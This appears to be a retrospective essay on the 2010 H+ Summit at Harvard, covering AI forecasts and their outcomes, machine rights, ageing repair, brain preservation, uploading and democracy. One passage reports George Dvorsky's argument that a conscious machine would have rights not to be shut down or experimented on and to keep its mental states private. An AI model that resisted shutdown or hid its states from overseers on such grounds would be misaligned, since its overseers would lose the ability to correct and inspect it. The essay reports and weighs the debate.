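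Wolfram said that intelligence has no abstract definition. He thought the weather does computations as sophisticated as a brain's, so the hard part of AI is making a machine's computations resemble human ones. He said his question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, would fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it had too much knowledge to seem human.

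### How the AI forecasts turned out

Arel's forecast has proved the most accurate. Neural networks with many layers transformed image recognition from 2012, and the leading AI systems of late 2026 combine such networks with learning from rewards. But these systems took much longer to arrive than the few years he predicted, they do not copy the cortex closely, and they learned mainly from enormous amounts of human writing.

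The artificial scientists Goertzel predicted came later than he expected and by a different method. AI systems now prove theorems, write research software and help to design experiments, but they developed from language models, with little contribution from OpenCog. The robot children he predicted did not appear by 2020. He had expected a machine with a toddler's abilities to come before one that could do science, but the reverse happened. The date of his 2030 forecast is still a few years off. So far only a small number of people, many of them paralysed, have experimental implants that let them control a computer.

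Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 has not arrived either. Engineers have built very capable machines without a working simulation of the human brain, so he may prove right about machine intelligence but wrong about how people would achieve it. Researchers still use Goodman's approach in statistics and in the study of human reasoning, but the leading AI systems do not rely on it. Those systems also run on conventional chips rather than quantum processors like Rose's.

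Wolfram was the most reluctant forecaster, but his predictions held up rather well. After his talk, Lightman suggested that people who couldn't program might one day be like people who can't read. According to Scarlato, Wolfram disagreed because people would be able to specify a program in ordinary language. Millions now do, mostly with language models. Wolfram also expected people to find more of their technology by searching among possible programs, and to understand less of how it worked. Training a neural network is a kind of search, and researchers still struggle to explain the results. But training improves a network in small steps, while Wolfram expected the most original inventions to come from searches that didn't start from anything familiar.

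### Danger

The speakers had much less to say about what might go wrong. The New Atlantis (2010) thought that Goertzel, in the last talk on Saturday, was the first person at the conference to use the word "ethics". Arel, who spoke just before him, had said that people should discuss the moral, economic and regulatory questions before AGI arrived.

Goertzel said that the ethical questions were important and might suit another talk, but that he had no time for them. He said the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people was scary but not bad. When he replied to the shout about parasites that people would be part of the machines, someone else called out, "What you mean 'we,' human?"

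The hecklers had a point, because Goertzel had also told the audience that people could no more predict what such an AI would do than a cockroach could predict which genes affect longevity. If that was true, he had little basis for promising that the AI would include them.

### Rights for conscious machines

George Dvorsky complained on Sunday morning that ethics had been missing from the conference. His own talk was about harm that people might do to machines. In *When the Turing Test is not enough*, he argued that a being with subjective awareness deserves moral consideration, whether it is made of cells or chips. He called the view that the material matters "substrate chauvinism". He thought robots without awareness deserve no moral consideration, so it would be acceptable to kick Big Dog, a four-legged military robot.

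He wanted legal protection in place before any conscious machine existed. He used animals as a warning, because people have treated them as property for thousands of years and campaigners have found the habit very hard to change. He also feared that researchers who simulated parts of brains might create moments of terror without knowing it.

Dvorsky said the Turing test cannot show whether a machine is aware, because it examines only behaviour. He proposed that scientists identify the functions that produce awareness in human brains and then look for the same functions in machines. In his view, a machine that qualified as a person would have the right not to be confined, experimented on or shut down. It would also own its source code and have a right to keep its mental states private.

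The New Atlantis called Dvorsky's talk the first serious, thoughtful one of the conference, but raised several objections. It asked how a test based on awareness would apply to babies or people in a temporary coma. Babies are not much of a problem for Dvorsky, since they are presumably aware, but he would need to explain why people keep their rights while unconscious. The post also asked whether ignoring our sympathy for a kicked robot might be bad for us, which Dvorsky did not address.

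Its other objection was that special rights for machines, such as owning their source code, contradict the claim that the material doesn't matter. This objection is weaker because Dvorsky's opposition to patents on life covered a person's own genome, which is a close human equivalent of source code. He could say that both rights protect the same interest in controlling what one is made from. When Dvorsky made the case again in writing, Smith (2012), a lawyer writing for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, rejected the whole idea and denied that machine "minds" would be minds.

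Dvorsky's method for detecting awareness is more open to doubt. It might work for a machine that copied a human brain, but it would be much less useful for one with a different design, which could be aware in some other way without the human functions. Kurzweil had told the same audience that no imaginable experiment could prove that something was conscious, and that if a machine seemed conscious to him, he would have to make a "leap of faith". The issue was still unsettled in 2026, when AI companies publicly disagreed over whether to protect their models' welfare and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published *AI and Consciousness: A Skeptical Overview*.

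## What did the speakers say about ageing, brain preservation and the right to enhancement?

Aubrey de Grey treats ageing as a maintenance problem. The chemistry that keeps a body alive also damages it slightly, and this damage builds up from before birth and eventually causes the illnesses of old age. At the first H+ Summit, in December 2009, he argued that doctors who treat those illnesses act too late, because the damage behind them keeps growing. Other researchers hoped to slow the damage by adjusting the body's chemistry, but he thought nobody understood that chemistry well enough to do more good than harm. He wanted to let the damage happen and repair it before it made anyone ill.

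He divides the damage into seven kinds, each needing its own repair. For example, when a tissue loses cells that the body does not replace, doctors might use stem cells to supply new ones. He pointed out that plenty of Volkswagen Beetles were still running after 50 years, not because they were sturdier than the average car but because their owners loved them and kept fixing them.

### Longevity escape velocity

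De Grey expected the first thorough set of repairs to give people about 30 extra years. Researchers would improve the repairs during that time, so patients who came back for more would get better ones. If the improvements came quickly enough, patients would put off old age indefinitely. He calls this longevity escape velocity.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman gains one unit of damage a year and becomes frail at 80 units, and the first therapies can repair a quarter of the damage. Treatment at 60 takes her from 60 units down to 45, and by 80 she is back up to 65. Repeating the same therapies would get her down only to 60, because they can't repair the other three-quarters of her lifetime damage, and she would be frail at 100. But if doctors have meanwhile learned to repair half of the damage they previously couldn't, she drops to 30 units, which leaves her in better condition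 than she was after her treatment at 60.

De Grey added that the improvements could get smaller each time and still be enough. He expected them because engineers tend to keep refining an invention once it exists, as they did with aircraft. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, since he also said that progress in aircraft slowed around 1970, when public and commercial pressure fell away. His argument also applies only after somebody has delivered the first 30 years, which would take breakthroughs that he agreed were very hard to predict.

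### What de Grey said at Harvard

Scarlato and Fight Aging! both describe de Grey's Harvard talk as being about how the public and the press misjudge research on ageing. This fits the title announced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil to keynote “H+ Summit @ Harvard* (2010), "Hype and anti-hype in academic biogerontology research". Ben Goertzel instead said the talk was about the Methuselarity, a name that de Grey's friend Paul Hynek had given to the point at which people reach escape velocity. Goertzel may have confused it with the December talk, which was on that subject. In Bishop's transcript of the Harvard talk, de Grey outlines escape velocity in his opening remarks and then says, "I am not going to talk about this today."

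His main example was telomerase. The ends of chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter when a cell divides, and after enough divisions the cell stops working properly. The enzyme telomerase rebuilds the ends, so many people had come to think of it as a fountain of youth. De Grey showed a well-known paper whose title announced an "Extension of Life-Span" in human cells. The cells were in a dish, and the experiment had not lengthened anybody's life. (Scarlato's log accidentally reverses the point by leaving out the word "not".)

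He then traced a more recent finding from the research paper to the press. The paper described one small part of the process that keeps cells from dividing. The press release was headed "Scientists solve ageing puzzle", and the mainstream press reported the finding as the discovery of the secret of ageing.

He used "anti-hype" to mean excessive scepticism. He quoted a fellow scientist's joke that the one thing all past anti-ageing practitioners had in common was that they were dead. He also disliked the saying among gerontologists that ageing is not a disease, because it gave governments a reason not to fund research on ageing.

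De Grey wanted citizen scientists to watch for both errors and explain publicly what was wrong. As evidence that this could work, he cited an episode from his own career. Technology Review published a profile of him in 2005, with editorials he considered insulting, and then ran a competition for critics who thought his plan was pseudoscience. The judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that the critics had not shown the plan to be unworthy of discussion. De Grey told the audience this was a success, but left out that the judges had also found no compelling case for the plan. The judges were eminent scientists and technologists, so the episode is little evidence of what amateurs could do.

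De Grey told the audience there was a respectable chance of extending life with such repairs within three decades, or by about 2040. In his keynote, Kurzweil called de Grey too conservative about escape velocity. De Grey (2025) was still defending damage repair against pessimists in *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, at a conference in Dublin, though by then start-ups were working on it. His immediate goal was to rejuvenate mice. No treatment has yet given people anything like 30 extra years.

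### The Brain Preservation Prize

John Smart, who ran the Acceleration Studies Foundation, proposed brain preservation for people who would die before such treatments arrived. About 57 million people were dying every year, and Smart thought that many of them might choose it. In his talk he announced a prize for a method that could preserve their brains.

A winning method had to preserve a whole brain so well that, in the words quoted by Reason, "every neuronal process and every synaptic connection remains intact and traceable" with an electron microscope. Neuronal processes are the fibres that lead to synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. An anonymous donor had promised $100,000, a quarter for the first team to preserve a mouse brain and the rest for the first to preserve a pig brain.

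Smart favoured plastination. Soon after death, a technician pumps glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place. Osmium tetroxide then does the same for fats, including those in cell membranes. Finally, a liquid resin soaks into the brain in rising concentrations and hardens, leaving a black block of plastic that needs no refrigeration. Smart thought the procedure might cost $20,000, and less than $5,000 once machines could do it. Families could keep the block in a cemetery or, if the law allowed, at home.

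Smart gave several reasons for preserving brains, including research and memorials for relatives. The most ambitious was that a future computer might bring the person back. He compared the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person who believes in God gives up little and might gain everything. Schulman complained in The New Atlantis that Smart kept asking for donations. A $50 donation, which Bailey made, came with entry to a raffle for an iPod.

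Kenneth Hayworth, Smart's partner in the project, spoke next. He predicted that scientists would map every synapse in a human brain within a decade. He said it was almost certainly possible to extract a mind from a plastic-embedded brain, and that this would happen within 50 years. Schulman noticed that Hayworth had also called the self an illusion, which seemed to leave nothing worth preserving. This objection is weak because people who call the self an illusion usually mean that there is no inner observer separate from a person's thoughts and memories, and Hayworth could still want to preserve those thoughts and memories.

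### How the prize and the forecasts turned out

A team from the Californian company 21st Century Medicine won both parts of the prize, in 2016 with a rabbit brain and in 2018 with a pig brain. Robert McIntyre, who led the work, says in *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* that he came across the prize while working on a thesis about simulated robots.

In *Proposal for a Brain Preservation Technology Prize*, Hayworth expected an entrant to use either extreme cold or chemical fixing followed by embedding in plastic. McIntyre's team won by combining fixing with cold instead of using plastination. They pumped in glutaraldehyde, added an antifreeze, and cooled the brain to about −135°C, where it turns glassy without forming ice. A brain preserved this way must stay in a freezer, so Smart's idea of a block on a shelf is still unproven for whole brains.

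The judges did not check every synapse, either. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *What is Brain Preservation?*, they took random samples from each brain and looked for cracks and damaged cells. This is a sensible way to find widespread damage, but it can miss small gaps. For instance, if 30 random samples all looked perfect, nearly 10 per cent of the brain could still be faulty.

McIntyre later co-founded Nectome, a company that planned to offer the procedure to terminally ill people. The plan caused an outcry in 2018 because glutaraldehyde is fatal, and the MIT Media Lab ended a research contract that had linked Nectome to the laboratory of Ed Boyden, who also spoke at the summit.

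Hayworth's ten-year forecast failed by a wide margin. In 2024 researchers published a map of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. That year another team mapped about a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in similar detail, roughly a millionth of a brain. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so if the mapped volume doubled every year, researchers would complete a map of a whole human brain in about 2044.

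His 50-year forecast, which runs to 2060, could therefore still come true despite the delay in mapping, but a map would not be enough. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 nerve cells since 1986, and they still can't fully reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram shows which cells connect but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect one another.

### Would the copy be the same person?

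The philosopher Patrick Hopkins argued on Sunday that even a perfect scan would not save anyone. According to Scarlato, he said he would love to be uploaded but that it would not work.

Hopkins started with language. Supporters of uploading say that the mind is "in" the brain and that a machine could "transfer" it to a computer. This makes the mind sound like an object that can leave one container and enter another. People who believe in souls can accept that, he said, but most transhumanists believe that the mind is something the brain does. His main argument was then roughly as follows:

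1. Uploading would produce a copy with the same structure and behaviour as the original mind.
2. The copy would consist of different matter and have a different history.
3. Things that differ in these ways are two things, however similar they are.
4. The copy would therefore be somebody else, and making it would not keep the original person alive.

Hopkins answered the objection that a person is really a pattern by saying that a pattern is a way of arranging matter, and that nobody can remove it and move it elsewhere.

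He illustrated this with a gunman who promises to copy your mind into the next room before he shoots you, so you might hope to wake up there. Suppose the gunman makes the copy and then says he was joking about the shooting. You are still in your chair, so the person next door must be someone else. Your relation to the copy would have been the same if he had fired.

Schulman, in The New Atlantis, called Hopkins's talk easily the best of the conference so far. But he pointed out that Hopkins had assumed conscious copies were possible and had ignored the trouble they would cause. A copy might remember committing a crime that only the original had committed, and a court would have to decide whether to punish it.

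The point about language is the weakest part of the case, because a misleading metaphor can still describe something that works. People speak of transferring money between banks without believing that money has a soul. The philosopher John Danaher treated the argument from metaphor separately from the rest when he assessed Hopkins's later article for IEET.

One of Schulman's readers objected to the premise about matter, saying that bodies replace their matter all the time and people survive it. Mark Gubrud, who had made a similar case against uploading in 2003, answered that this replacement is gradual. The reader then asked whether a person would cease to exist if their matter were replaced faster than some limit. Gubrud said there was no such limit, and that he only wanted people to describe the process accurately.

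The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a way to upload a brain gradually by replacing its parts over time. If each new part did the same job as the old one, the patient could stay awake throughout. There would never be two people, and there would be no obvious moment at which the patient died. This is the best reply to Hopkins's general claim that uploading will not work, but it doesn't apply to a brain preserved in a block of plastic, because its owner died before any scanning began.

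Supporters of preservation need a different answer. Hayworth (2010) argued in *Killed by bad philosophy* that preserving a brain and later uploading it would cure death. Walker (2011) held in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading poses no harder problem of identity than the body-swap cases philosophers already discuss. The most promising answer comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, even if Hopkins is right that the copy is a different person, the dying could reasonably value having a successor with their memories and character.

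Many people with a gun to their heads would find little comfort in that, but Smart's wager depends on it. If only strict identity counts and Hopkins is right, people who preserve their brains in order to live again have no chance of doing so, however good the chemistry is.

### Who should decide?

Ronald Bailey spoke about whether voters should have any say over such choices. Bailey (2010) told the audience that a strong democracy threatened the technologies they were hoping for. Two weeks earlier, he said, the Ohio Senate had voted to ban human-animal hybrids. The bill covered mythical creatures like minotaurs, but it would also have outlawed real experiments, such as putting human stem cells into mice to study brain disease.

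He had set out the theory in Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, a paper for a university workshop. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he argued that reasonable people will always disagree about the meaning of life, and that it is wrong for one group to use the state to suppress another's reasonable view. He considered transhumanism a reasonable view, so he concluded that a majority had no more right to ban enhancement than to choose people's spouses.

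Bailey's history was less convincing. He told the summit that courts, never votes, had lifted the old restrictions on private life. But according to his own paper, 38 American states banned marriage between black and white people by the 1920s, and only 16 still did when the Supreme Court ended the bans in 1967. Elected legislatures had repealed most of the other 22 bans.

He also praised the United States as the only leading democracy with no national bans on the technologies he listed, and the audience applauded. But he mentioned that American regulators had stopped a fertility treatment that gave a child genetic material from three people. In 2015 Britain's Parliament voted to allow a related treatment, while Congress barred American regulators from approving it.

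James Hughes was Bailey's main opponent, though he did not answer him directly at the summit. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) defended liberal democracy against transhumanists who would rather rely on rich patrons or a benevolent AI. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, a third of respondents would not say that liberal democracy was the best existing political system. Hughes thought that transhumanists could win majorities and that better-informed and cognitively enhanced citizens would make democracy work better.

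Hughes and Bailey agreed more than Bailey's criticism suggests. Hughes also wanted to protect people's control over their own minds, bodies and reproduction, and Bailey accepted democracy within constitutional limits. They differed over whether transhumanists should try to persuade the public or seek protection from it. Bailey's approach is safer for a small minority, but in the long run, judges who protect unpopular rights depend on politicians to appoint them and voters to tolerate them.

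At Harvard, Hughes argued that transhumanists were repeating Enlightenment quarrels, including the dispute between popular government and rule by experts. He cited the Marquis de Condorcet, who had predicted an end to slavery and to involuntary death. Schulman agreed in The New Atlantis that transhumanists should study these debates, but thought Hughes had missed the lesson of Condorcet's life. Condorcet wrote his prediction while hiding from French revolutionaries who also claimed to be building a radiant future. Hughes had discussed the revolutionary Terror in his January essay and noted that the Enlightenment had also produced liberalism.

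Schulman's stronger objection was to Bailey. In The New Atlantis, he wrote that Bailey had called limits on embryo research a form of tyranny without asking whether embryos have rights. If embryos are human beings, Schulman argued, such limits protect a vulnerable minority. He did not claim to have settled the question, and he acknowledged that Bailey might have dealt with it elsewhere.

The objection exposes a gap in Bailey's argument. He made an exception for laws that prevent force or fraud, and the two sides dispute whether destroying an embryo counts as force. He could reply that the state should stay out because reasonable people disagree, but staying out would let the research go ahead, as one side wants. Another speaker, Millie Ray, mentioned stem cells that scientists can make without embryos. These avoid much of the problem in practice but don't settle whether embryos have rights.

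David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering would be even harder to treat as a private matter. He proposed choosing genes that make children less sensitive to pain and happier by default, replacing farmed meat with meat grown in laboratories, and redesigning ecosystems so that wild animals no longer suffer. Parents might claim the choice of genes as their own, but redesigning an ecosystem would affect everyone who lives in it.
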